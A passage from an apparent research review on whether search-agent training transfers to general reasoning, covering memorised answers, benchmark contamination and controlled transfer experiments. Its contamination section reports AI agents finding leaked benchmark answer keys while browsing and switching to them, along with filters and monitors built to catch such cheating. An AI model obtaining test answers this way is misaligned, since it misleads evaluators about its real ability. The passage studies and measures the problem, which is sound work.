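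Larger datasets may help because they include rare solution methods. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, and the larger datasets covered more of the uncommon ones. After training on more data, models used these methods more often on unfamiliar tasks and solved more questions with them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also looks for an explanation in the training data, but for models that handle images, and proposes filtering the SFT examples.

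Some of the gap between the SFT and RL models may have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question, one of Hou and colleagues' SFT models scored 1.1% and the RL model scored 45.7%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model probably failed to give its answers in a form the grader could read.

These results imply that, for search agents, the variety of the questions matters more than the choice between SFT and RL. Lin and colleagues' model ignored the part of the prompt that never changed. In search training, every question may have a hidden entity, true clues and an answer that can be found on the web. Adding several thousand questions with the same structure wouldn't change that, whichever method the developers used. They would need questions with a different structure, including some that are better answered by calculation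 than by searching.

### Where a routine becomes a strategy

A routine can be broad enough that it is hard to classify as either a memorised pattern or a learned strategy. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the model trained with random names for the moves, but without worked reasoning, could follow almost any new set of names, but it was no better at harder puzzles than the model trained on fixed names. With two boxes on a larger grid, it solved 9%, compared with 19% for the fixed-name model.

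Kabra and colleagues' results are harder to classify. Their most useful training questions were chains of relations, such as the sister of a friend of someone's parent. Since the people were fictional, an agent couldn't have memorised any facts that would help elsewhere. Yet the trained agents improved on all six benchmarks of real search questions. On FRAMES, whose questions can require many linked facts, one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 16.2 to 35.4 on a scale from 0 to 100. The agents had learned to look up one link and use the result to find the next. They could still do this when the subject and writing style changed completely, so it seems to be more than a memorised pattern. But in every test they still had a search engine and a chain of facts to follow, so the gains aren't evidence of general reasoning either.

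Identifying which changes a skill survives is more useful than deciding whether to call it a routine or a strategy. If a developer only wants an agent that finds facts, a routine that works on every common form of search question is as good as a strategy. To support a claim about reasoning in general, the skill has to work when the agent has no search engine and the questions take an unfamiliar form.

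Even then, the routine might solve some mathematics problems. Listing and checking candidates is enough to solve the remainder puzzle whose answer was 23, but not to prove that every other solution differs from 23 by a multiple of 105, because no list can cover infinitely many solutions.

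## Answers recalled from training or found leaked on the web

An agent can also answer a question correctly without a good strategy or even a useful routine. It may have learned the answer in training, or it may find the benchmark's answer key while browsing. We can't tell either case from successful research by the final score alone.

The fullest study of recalled answers is *LiveBrowseComp*, which researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu published in May 2026. Before writing their new benchmark, they ran three diagnostic tests on older ones.

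### What models know before they search

In the first test, six large models had no tools and had to answer questions from memory. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, HLE and GAIA. Each model had four attempts per question, and the researchers counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. Across the 24 pairs of model and benchmark, scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of BrowseComp this way, and Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% of BrowseComp-ZH.

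A model looks more knowledgeable when it gets four attempts instead of one, especially as the prompt told models to commit to their best guess. A model with a 14% chance of guessing each answer would get about 45% of the questions right at least once in four attempts ($1 - 0.86^4 \approx 0.45$). If MiniMax M2.5 got the same questions right every time, its single-attempt score would be 44.5%. Its actual single-attempt score is somewhere between 14% and 44.5%, and even 14% is high for questions that are supposed to require hours of browsing.

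Search raised MiniMax M2.5's BrowseComp score by 28.5 points to 73.0%, still counting the best of four attempts. It raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro depended on search for far more of its score.

Search added much less on HLE, raising MiniMax M2.5's score by 5.8 points, Kimi K2.6's by 9.0 and that of ByteDance's Seed 2.0 by 8.0, from 50.2% without tools. A closed-book HLE score is harder to interpret than a BrowseComp score, because the model may have worked an answer out instead of remembering it. BrowseComp answers are mostly facts that can't be deduced, such as how much a crowdfunding campaign raised.

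### Searching with the evidence removed

The second test used BrowseComp-Plus, whose fixed collection comes with labels showing which documents support each answer. The researchers deleted those documents from the search index, leaving only irrelevant material and pages that looked promising but didn't help. The agents could search as usual but could never find support for the right answer.

| Model | No tools (%) | Search, supporting documents removed (%) |
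|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 |

Every model did worse with this weakened search engine than with no search engine. The researchers conclude that agents mainly use search to confirm their own guesses, and drop even correct guesses that they can't confirm. The researchers call this intrinsic knowledge dependence.

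The instructions may account for part of the fall. The closed-book prompt told models to give a best guess when unsure, while the default search prompt told them to cross-check evidence and "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent that withholds its guess because it found no support is following the search prompt. A better control would have required a best guess in both conditions.

The result also limits how much of the agents' scores memory can explain. If the agents had been answering from memory regardless of what they found, deleting the documents would have made little difference. Their scores depended on finding the right pages, even if many of those pages only confirmed a guess.

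In the third test, the researchers traced where the key information in each query had first appeared. For every model, more than half of the queries relied on information from the model's own reasoning rather than from a search result, and the share rose above 60% later in the attempt. When a search returned a supporting document, the four models examined used it within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time.

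A query that starts from a guess can be a good one. The agent that found the *Fate Core* campaign was right to put "ENnie" into its first query from memory. It is more worrying when an agent ignores a useful document.

The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* concludes from these results that leading agents "don't actually research" on established benchmarks. That is too strong a claim about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which more than tripled its BrowseComp score by searching.

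### Questions about the last 90 days

The new benchmark has 335 questions, each of which depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the researchers built it. They started from recent entries in databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and left out anything widely reported. One question is about an eight-minute film released in March 2026. One of the clues is that a company that produced the film is named after a budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero.

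Three people tried each question, and the researchers dropped it if any of them solved it within half an hour. Other checkers looked for older pages with the same information.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, each of the 11 models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in its results table range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6. DeepSeek V3.2 had the smallest drop, but its BrowseComp score may have come from a different harness.

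The new questions don't seem to be harder for people. Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 31% of them and 30% of BrowseComp's. The new questions may still be harder for agents for reasons unrelated to memory. For example, all the agents used the same search service, which may cover very recent pages poorly.

Memory does not appear to be the main reason for the drop. MiniMax M2.5 answered almost twice as many BrowseComp questions from memory as GLM 5.1 did, yet its score fell slightly less, by 32.4 points compared with 34.1.

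Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, trained a 9-billion-parameter search agent that scored 61.6% on BrowseComp and 31.3% on LiveBrowseComp. Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, dropped by almost exactly as much. The harnesses differ, but the smaller model should remember far fewer obscure facts, so something besides recall probably contributes to its gap. Search routines learned from BrowseComp-style training questions may be part of the explanation.

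LiveBrowseComp shows clearly that models often know BrowseComp answers without searching, but it is less clear how many points that knowledge adds to their search scores. The first finding is already a problem for claims about transfer, because broad knowledge helps on both BrowseComp and HLE. A model may score well on both because it knows many facts rather than because its search skill carried over to reasoning.

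### When recalled knowledge cancels out

Whatever a search-trained model learned in pretraining, its base model learned too. If we test both in the same harness and subtract the base model's score from the trained model's, that knowledge should account for little of the difference.

It drops out completely only if training leaves the use of that knowledge unchanged. Let $k$ be the share of questions whose answer the model could come up with from memory, $v$ its success rate on those questions, and $d$ its success rate on the rest, where it has to discover the answer. Its score is

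$$S = k\,v + (1-k)\,d$$

and if training adds no new facts, the change in score is

$$\Delta S = k\,\Delta v + (1-k)\,\Delta d$$

Suppose a base model can recall 30% of the answers but gets only $v = 40\%$ of those questions right, because it pursues other leads or never states its guess. It also discovers $d = 10\%$ of the remaining answers, so its score is $0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.19$. Training then teaches it to guess early and look for confirmation, which raises $v$ to 80% and leaves $d$ unchanged. The score rises to 0.31. Training caused the whole 12-point gain, but the model is no better at finding answers it doesn't already know.

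Search training could easily teach this habit, because the reward depends on the final answer and the agent can answer some training questions, like the one that led to Cleopatra, from memory.

The strategy of guessing an answer and then verifying it could transfer to some mathematics problems, where a model can substitute its guess back into an equation. It should help most where the model's first guess is often right, and less on problems unlike anything in its training, where the model has fewer good guesses to verify.

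The share $k$ can also change. Pang and colleagues warn that models may memorise benchmark-specific information during training, which they call internal leakage. The base model also has any such information learned in pretraining, but only the trained model has what was learned from the search trajectories, so its effect remains after the subtraction and is counted as transfer.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) reports that contamination had worsened sharply within a month and had reached base models fresh from pretraining. It checks whether a model's own output reproduces benchmark items. For GPQA, the strictest check requires the full question, all the answer choices and the text of the correct answer in a single generated item. A model that reproduces an item this fully has very probably seen it before.

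A model can sometimes answer a secret test question from memory, because the facts behind the question may be public. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this derivative contamination. HLE's question about the hummingbird's tail could be an example.

### How an agent finds the answer key

Leaked answers reach the model during the test. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) first measured the problem in three search agents from Perplexity. The agents retrieved a page from a Hugging Face copy of the benchmark on about 3.4% of HLE questions, about 1% of SimpleQA questions, and between 1.9% and 4.2% of GPQA questions. In one HLE attempt, the agent worked out an answer, saw that the dataset gave a different one, and switched to it.

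Retrieving a page from a benchmark's repository doesn't mean the agent found the answer there. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels of leak and detect each in a different way:

| Level | What the agent finds | How Wang and colleagues detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata | Search results that point to a benchmark or an exam site | Match web addresses against a list of sites and keywords |
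| Question context | The question's own wording or source passage, without the answer | Measure the longest stretch of text shared with the question, as a fraction of the question's length |
| Explicit answer | The question together with its correct answer | Ask a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, whether the page has both |

The address check flags any page on GitHub and any address containing "test" or "question", so it will flag many pages that contain no leaked answers. The check for explicit answers is much stricter. It requires long passages of the question word for word, paired with the right answer, and doesn't count practice questions that change the patient's age or lab values. On one benchmark, human reviewers agreed with everything it flagged, but it missed about one leak in six.

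Wang and colleagues applied these checks to Tongyi DeepResearch on six sets of medical and biological questions. The one from HLE contains 149 biology and chemistry questions, chosen after reviewers had removed faulty items. They also tested the agent with web search switched off, along with its base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. All figures are percentages:

| Benchmark | Base model | Agent, search off | Agent, search on | Questions with an explicit leak | Accuracy on leaked questions |
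|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.6 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.7 | 97 |
| MMLU (medical) | 89.7 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 7.7 | 98 |
| MedMCQA | 70.3 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 24.3 | 95 |
| MedXpertQA | 21.8 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 74 |
| HLE (149 questions) | 12.8 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 100 |
| Medbullets | 67.5 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 | 89 |

Explicit answers had a dramatic effect when they turned up. In the 39 cases on MedQA, the agent's working answer was right 8% of the time before it found the key and 90% afterwards. Wang and colleagues also fitted a Cox model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here it describes how soon an agent reaches the correct answer:

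$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,\exp(\beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3)$$

Here $h(t)$ is the chance of reaching the correct answer at turn $t$ if the agent hasn't reached it before, and $h_0(t)$ is that chance without any leak. Each $x$ changes from 0 to 1 once the agent has encountered that level of leak. On the HLE questions, seeing an explicit answer multiplied the chance by 8.9, though with only five such turns the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32. Benchmark metadata had no clear effect on the HLE questions and was associated with slower success on the other five sets.

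### How far leaks raise a score

The effect on a benchmark's total depends on how common leaks are and how much they help:

$$\text{inflation} = \ell \times (a_{\text{leak}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Here $\ell$ is the share of questions with a leak, and $a_{\text{leak}}$ and $a_{\text{clean}}$ are the accuracies on those questions with and without access to the leak.

When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 points. On HLE, where 3.4% of questions were affected, that would lower the total score by about half a point ($0.034 \times 15$). Pang and colleagues found a much larger effect when they audited open agents that lead on benchmarks such as BrowseComp. One of these, Agents-A1, had a leakage rate of 11.2%. With the leaks blocked, it still answered correctly in 46.5% of the affected attempts, down from 91.6%, and its overall score fell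 from 63.4% to 58.3%.

Wang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4% on HLE. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8% and its score of 20.8% on the 77 questions where it encountered no leak of any kind. But those 77 questions may be harder than the others. For most of the other questions, the most serious sign of a leak was a flagged web address.

The explicit leaks give a firmer estimate. There were only three on HLE, and the agent got all three questions right. If it would otherwise have answered them at its search-off rate of 15.4%, the leaks added about 1.7 points. Search added 9.4 points in total, so most of the gain did not come from leaks that the detector caught. By the same calculation, leaks added 5.4 points on MedMCQA, which dates from 2022 and has been copied widely. That is more than a third of what search added there.

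Frequent leaks don't always inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it already scored 97% without search, so the leaks could add at most three points. With search, it scored 99%.

Subtracting the base model's score removes the effect of answers recalled from pretraining, but not of answers leaked on the web. An agent that has learned to search longer and word its queries better will also find more leaked answers. WebExplorer made more tool calls after RL, and each extra call was another chance to come across a copy of HLE. Its HLE gain from RL was so small that a few more leaked answers could account for much of it, and nobody has published an audit that would settle whether they do.

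The search-off column avoids the problem. It also gives the closed-book comparison with the base model that Tongyi's developers left out of their report. The agent beat Qwen3-30B-A3B on all six sets, by 2.2 to 6.7 points. The gain on HLE amounts to only four questions, but the 6.7-point gain on MedXpertQA, which has 2,450 questions, is far too large to be chance.

Wang and colleagues conclude that training improved the model's underlying reasoning. They may be right, but Du and colleagues list continual pretraining, SFT and RL among Tongyi's training stages. The extra pretraining could have added medical knowledge, and SFT could have passed on a teacher's reasoning. The gain is evidence that the training as a whole transferred to closed-book questions, but we can't tell how much of the gain came from learning to search.

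### What blocking websites misses

Du and colleagues masked links related to Hugging Face when they tested OpenSeeker-v2. Many papers mention no such precaution. Masking these links removes the best-known source of leaks but not the others. Tongyi DeepResearch found one MedQA answer on the homework site Chegg, and Wang and colleagues' list of sources includes flashcard sites and a research article that prints some of MedXpertQA's questions.

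*ResearchGym* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents attempt real AI research problems. It blocks 160 web addresses for just five tasks, including 57 on the preprint server where many of the original papers appeared and 31 mirrors or archives.

Matching names is unreliable too. Han and colleagues' detector flagged any Hugging Face address containing "hle", so it would flag a dataset with "athletes" in its address and miss a copy of HLE posted under another name. Benchmark developers often embed a unique string, called a canary, so that AI companies can keep the questions out of their training data. Han and colleagues found that people who re-uploaded HLE and GPQA had sometimes removed the canary. Restricting access to the official dataset doesn't keep the questions private once someone has posted an open copy.

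They also limited the agents to pages from before each benchmark's release. HLE scores fell, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research, Perplexity's most thorough agent. Leaks outside Hugging Face may explain some of the drop, but the filter also removed legitimate new research and may have let through pages with no recorded date. GPQA scores barely changed under any of these restrictions, or even with search switched off, so leaks seem to have little effect on them.

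A fixed collection of documents gives experimenters more control. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on the 830 questions of BrowseComp-Plus and on newer collections of 6 million and 553 million documents. But a closed collection can still contain the answers. Valyu Deep Research, which searches curated sources, had no leaks on 100 MedQA questions. However, it also searches the medical database PubMed, and PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts, so Wang and colleagues found leaks on most of the PubMedQA questions they sampled. A model can also recall an answer from training even when the collection is closed.

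Pang and colleagues' harness filters queries, search results and page addresses, and isolates the code interpreter so that an agent can't use it to fetch answer files. Reading the trajectories afterwards can catch what filters miss. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had too many trajectories to read by hand, so it used language models to score them against a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark.

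Angulo and colleagues point out that the makers of a benchmark can't certify in advance that an agent won't find the answers, because that depends on the particular run. Whoever publishes the score therefore has to report the precautions. In their audit of model reports and evaluation papers, 21 documents described tests in which the system had some way to obtain answers, and only one of them fully described its controls. The two coders often disagreed about this item, so the count is approximate.

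Published rankings are also less reliable when systems are tested with different precautions against leaked answers. For example, Du and colleagues did not rerun REDSearcher with the same links masked, and a difference in masking could easily change scores by more than OpenSeeker-v2's narrow lead over REDSearcher on HLE.

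## What controlled training experiments find

Controlled training experiments remove many of the differences that make developers' agents hard to compare. Researchers train one model on one kind of task and test it on other kinds before and after the training. Several groups have done this with mathematics, household chores and online shopping, and the Chinese company Tencent has done it with web search.

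### A search agent that got worse at general tests

*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trained the search agent for its assistant, Yuanbao. The team started from Hunyuan3, a general model that could already reason well. In the first stage, they used RL on search tasks alone, drawn from real users' queries. The agent had three tools, for web, image and video search.

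Real queries often have no single right answer, so the reward came largely from other models trained to judge responses. One kind learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. It gives each response a score $r$, and the difference between two scores predicts which response wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A response that scores one point higher than another should beat it about 73% of the time. WebExplorer's reward depends on whether an answer is correct, but this reward also increases with anything that makes a response look better to the judges.

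Search-only training worked very well for search. On Tencent's internal test of questions that need several searches, average reward rose from 0.50 to 0.83, and it rose on the other four search tests too. But 15 of 18 general benchmarks fell, and the average change across all 18 was −2.0 points. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Base model (%) | After search-only RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
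| BBEH Mini (logic puzzles) | 40.2 | 34.6 |
| Minerva Math | 54.2 | 48.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 73.2 | 70.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.0 | 59.0 |
| AutoCodeBench v2 (programming) | 68.9 | 67.7 |
| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 20.4 | 22.8 |
| AMO Bench, English (mathematics) | 15.4 | 17.8 |
| AMO Bench, Chinese | 24.7 | 16.7 |

Many of the individual changes are too small to mean much. The AIME loss amounts to less than one problem, and the GPQA Diamond loss is about one standard error. AMO Bench scores rose by 2.4 points in English and fell by 8 in Chinese, which is more likely noise than a real difference between languages.

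The overall pattern, with scores falling on 15 of 18 benchmarks, is harder to attribute to chance. If each benchmark were equally likely to rise or fall, 15 or more would fall only about 0.4% of the time. The true probability is somewhat higher because two of the mathematics tests appear in both languages, so their results aren't fully independent.

The tables of scores don't include the model's size. Tencent found the same trade-off in a preliminary experiment on a small version of Hunyuan3, which uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, but it mainly used a version with 21 billion for the rest of the work, so the scores presumably come from the larger model. The tables also don't show whether the agent had its search tools during the general tests. If it did, the closed-book loss could be larger or smaller than 2 points.

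This is still the most direct test of the claim that search training improves reasoning in general, and the result is evidence against it. The damage could have come from the reward rather than from searching itself. Training on the same reward without any searching would separate the two, but the Yuanbao team did not test that.

### Why distillation repaired the loss and mixed training did not

In the second stage, the Yuanbao team trained four experts from the same base model, one each for mathematics, programming, logic and science. They then continued the search training while the agent also practised general questions. On those questions it learned by on-policy distillation, with the relevant expert grading every token of its answers:

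$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{expert}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{agent}}(y_t)}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token the agent wrote at position $t$, and each $\pi$ is a model's probability for that token. If the agent gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the expert would have given it 0.2, then $A_t = \ln(0.2/0.6) \approx -1.1$, and training makes that token less likely.

The team compared this method with three simpler ones. Averaging all 18 benchmarks gives a clear ranking:

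| Second stage | Average change from the base model | Benchmarks below the base model |
|---|---|---|
| None (search-only RL) | −2.0 | 15 |
| RL on search and general questions mixed | −2.1 | 12 |
| Distillation from one general teacher | −1.4 | 12 |
| Distillation from four experts, simpler expert training | −0.7 | 11 |
| Distillation from four experts, full method | +2.0 | 4 |

Adding general questions to the RL mix did not improve the average. The Yuanbao team attributes this to how little feedback ordinary RL provides. It gives a single reward for an answer thousands of tokens long, whereas an expert gives feedback on every token, even when the final answer is wrong.

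The quality of the teacher evidently mattered too, because the single general teacher also graded every token and its student still scored below the base model. "Simpler expert training" means that the experts were trained on problems of all difficulties from the start, instead of beginning with those of medium difficulty. This change alone lowered the final agent's score by 2.7 points on average.

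The full method also included much more training on general subjects, because each expert first went through its own RL. The final agent is therefore better described as gaining new skills than as recovering old ones. Some of its gains may also come from familiar questions. The experts' training sources included GPQA, AIME and BBH, the predecessor of BBEH, and the agent ended above the base model on GPQA Diamond, AIME 2025 and BBEH Mini. Distillation largely preserved search ability, and reward on the multi-search test rose slightly further, to 0.84.

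### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one simulated environment at a time and tested them in five. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions with a search engine. In WebShop, it buys a product that fits a description. In ALFWorld, it does household chores, in TextCraft it builds items as in the game Minecraft, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid.

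Agents improved enormously where they had trained, by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other environments they gained 3.3 and 3.4 points. The averages hide large differences, as the results for the 7-billion-parameter agent trained on SearchQA show:

| Test environment | Before | After training on SearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| WebShop | 28.6 | 47.1 |
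| BabyAI | 67.0 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 33.6 | 35.3 |
| ALFWorld | 26.6 | 16.8 |

Search training helped more with shopping than with search itself. In an example from Xi and colleagues, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the shop's search bar, while the trained one searched for the key details and picked the right product. This is near transfer, since shopping also involves writing search queries. The gain in BabyAI is more surprising because BabyAI has no search engine. The loss in ALFWorld may be due to its strict commands, since it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action.

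Training in BabyAI cut the larger agent's WebShop score from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues conclude that the agent came to depend on the list.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and found mostly losses. They used WebShop, ALFWorld, the puzzle Sokoban, and SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory. Because the model almost never succeeded in SciWorld, they first gave it SFT on attempts from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. They then used RL in one environment for 150 steps, with three repeats:

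| RL environment | Gain there (points) | Average change in the other three | Characters per observation | Steps per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 20.2 | −2.2 | 2,851 | 43.5 |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | −3.7 | 3,114 | 44.0 |
| WebShop | 28.7 | −4.7 | 3,063 | 33.9 |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | −6.7 | 1,572 | 42.0 |

All 12 scores in unfamiliar environments fell. Liu, Guan and colleagues propose that scores fall less when the training environment gives the agent more information to read at each step and requires longer plans. The last two columns show their measures of these features. Realism did not help, since training on the abstract Sokoban did less harm than training on the realistic household.

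With only four environments, almost any pair of features could be made to fit the results. ALFWorld's attempts are only 1.5 steps shorter than SciWorld's, which is weak evidence that its plans are simpler. A plainer explanation is that the more an agent learns in one environment, the more it loses in others. This was tested by training the Sokoban agent for twice as long. Its gain in Sokoban rose to 68.4 points, above ALFWorld's 60.6, and its average loss elsewhere grew to 4.7 points, still below ALFWorld's 6.7. So the amount learned matters, but the environment seems to matter too.

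Their next experiment is more convincing because it changed only one thing. In about half of the training attempts, they added text to the observations that was irrelevant to the goal, such as the colour of a wall or a shopping page on a monitor in the house. They did this for three training environments, starting from models with and without the SFT stage. Of 15 scores in unfamiliar environments, 11 rose, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same, for an average gain of 2.8 points. For the WebShop agent in the table, the average loss shrank from 4.7 points to 0.3. But too much irrelevant text made the training tasks too hard to learn.

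This is probably because the agent had to learn which parts of an observation matter, instead of relying on their usual position or wording. Web pages already contain a lot of irrelevant text, so if this explanation is right, search training should do relatively little harm. Tencent's agent still lost general ability, though it might have lost more if its search results had been less cluttered.

Both groups trained an agent in ALFWorld and tested it in WebShop. The WebShop score of Xi and colleagues' larger agent rose from 28.6 to 34.3, while the Llama agent's score fell from 38.3 to 30.5. The models belong to different families, and the Llama agent had also practised WebShop during supervised fine-tuning, so it had more WebShop skill to lose.

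### Training on mathematics alone

Experiments with mathematics are less similar to search, but they test far transfer more thoroughly. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first compared 18 published RL-trained models with their base models. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 in others. These averages are fragile, because a few models changed by more than 20 points and eight of the 18 got worse even in the subjects they had trained on.

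The researchers' own training runs are more informative. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason from a larger one, and trained it with RL on 40,000 mathematics problems. Its mathematics score rose by 3.1 points and its score on all other benchmarks fell by 1.8. It got better at programming but worse at answering questions about law, medicine and finance. The gap between mathematics and everything else widened during training, then levelled off after one full pass through the problems.

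Hu and colleagues attribute this to how similar the reasoning is. They had a strong model solve problems from every benchmark and another model label each step as planning, calculating, verifying and so on. They then compared how common each kind of step was in two subjects, $p_i$ and $q_i$, with the Jeffreys divergence:

$$J(P, Q) = \sum_i (p_i - q_i) \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The measure is zero when the mixes are identical. It was 0.18 between mathematics and programming and 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge questions, which fits the results of mathematics training. But the measure is the same in both directions, so by itself it cannot explain why training on knowledge questions raised mathematics scores while training on mathematics lowered scores on knowledge questions.

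They suggest that knowledge questions require a broader kind of reasoning that includes mathematical reasoning. If so, training on search might also transfer to other kinds of reasoning, since search questions are about the world too. But the model trained on knowledge questions got worse at the benchmarks in its own domain, which is odd if it had learned a broader way of reasoning.

Mixing subjects did not prevent losses here either. After RL on all three kinds of question, the model gained 1.9 points in programming but lost 2.2 on knowledge questions and 3.6 in mathematics.

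Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, are more optimistic about RL. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on one set of mathematics problems in two ways, by SFT on a larger model's solutions and by RL on the final answers:

| Benchmark | Base model (%) | After SFT (%) | After RL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
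| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false statements) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

To put transfer into one number, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index. For a group $g$ of benchmarks, they average the relative gains:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|g|} \sum_{b \in g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

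They then divide the gain on other tasks by the gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 100 means the other tasks improved as much as mathematics, relative to their starting scores. A negative index means they got worse while mathematics improved. Across more than 20 published models, those trained with RL had consistently higher indices than those trained with SFT.

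The sign of the index is useful, but its size can mislead. The RL model's index for other reasoning tasks is 79.6, mostly because its ACPBench score rose sixfold from a very low start. Without that benchmark, the index would be about 15. Dividing by the mathematics gain also inflates the index when that gain is small. Another SFT model, trained on solutions without long reasoning, improved only modestly at mathematics, and its index came out at 741.5.

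### Why the results point in different directions

Putting the RL experiments side by side shows how much the starting models differ:

| Experiment | Starting model | RL tasks | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao team | Hunyuan3, already a good reasoner | Search | −2.0 |
| Hu and colleagues | 1.5B model distilled for reasoning | Mathematics | −1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B, not trained for long reasoning | Mathematics | +1.4 |
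| Huan and colleagues | Qwen3-14B-Base, pretraining only | Mathematics | +14.2 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, not trained for long reasoning | One environment | +3.4 |
| Liu, Guan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B after SFT on agent tasks | One environment | −4.4 |

The averages cover different tests, so only their signs and rough sizes are comparable. Models tended to improve on other tasks when earlier training had left them plenty to learn, and to get worse when they were already well trained. Qwen3-14B-Base and the model behind rStar2-Agent both still had to learn to reason at length. The two runs by Hu and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of earlier training because they used the same RL method on the same subject, though the models also differ in size and family. Developers of search agents now mostly start from models that already reason well, such as Hunyuan3, so the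 negative results are probably more relevant to them.

Tongyi DeepResearch doesn't fit that pattern. It also started from a capable model, but it outscored that model on closed-book medical questions, perhaps because its training included more than RL.

The choice between SFT and RL also affects transfer. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, SFT on mathematics harmed programming and instruction following far more than RL did. But the losses at Tencent and in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* appeared during RL, so RL reduces the risk of such losses but doesn't eliminate it.

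The type of reward probably plays a part, but scores can fall even when the model isn't rewarded for pleasing a judge. Liu, Guan and colleagues rewarded only success at the task, and every other score still fell. What the model has to do to earn the reward may matter more. *Agentic Critical Training* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on household tasks from ALFWorld by having it reason about two possible actions and choose the better one, instead of acting. Although this training included no mathematics or science, the model had the highest average score on the mathematics test MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond of all the models compared, including the original.

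This is a case of far transfer from agent data. It may have worked because thinking and then choosing between two options is closer to taking an exam than to carrying out a task, and GPQA Diamond is itself multiple-choice. A search agent could train the same way, by judging which of two queries is better, but that would no longer be ordinary search training.

Longer training tends to cause larger losses on other tasks. The gap between mathematics and other subjects grew with the number of training steps in *Breaking Barriers*, and the Sokoban agent's performance on other tasks fell further when it trained for twice as long. Tencent's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was also five times the rate used in both of these experiments. Suitable rates vary with the model and the setup, so this is only a possible reason for its losses.

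Model size has made little difference to transfer so far. Xi and colleagues' two models improved by almost the same amount on other tasks, and Hu and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger models. But all of these models are small by current standards, and a frontier model might behave differently.

Similarity to the training task matters more, though subject matter alone is a poor measure of it. *SearchQA* and *WebShop* both require good queries, so skill carried over from one to the other. In *SciAgentGym* (2026), training a model on everyday tools such as web search, files and calendars made it worse at using scientific tools. Training it on the tools of one science helped it use those of other sciences.

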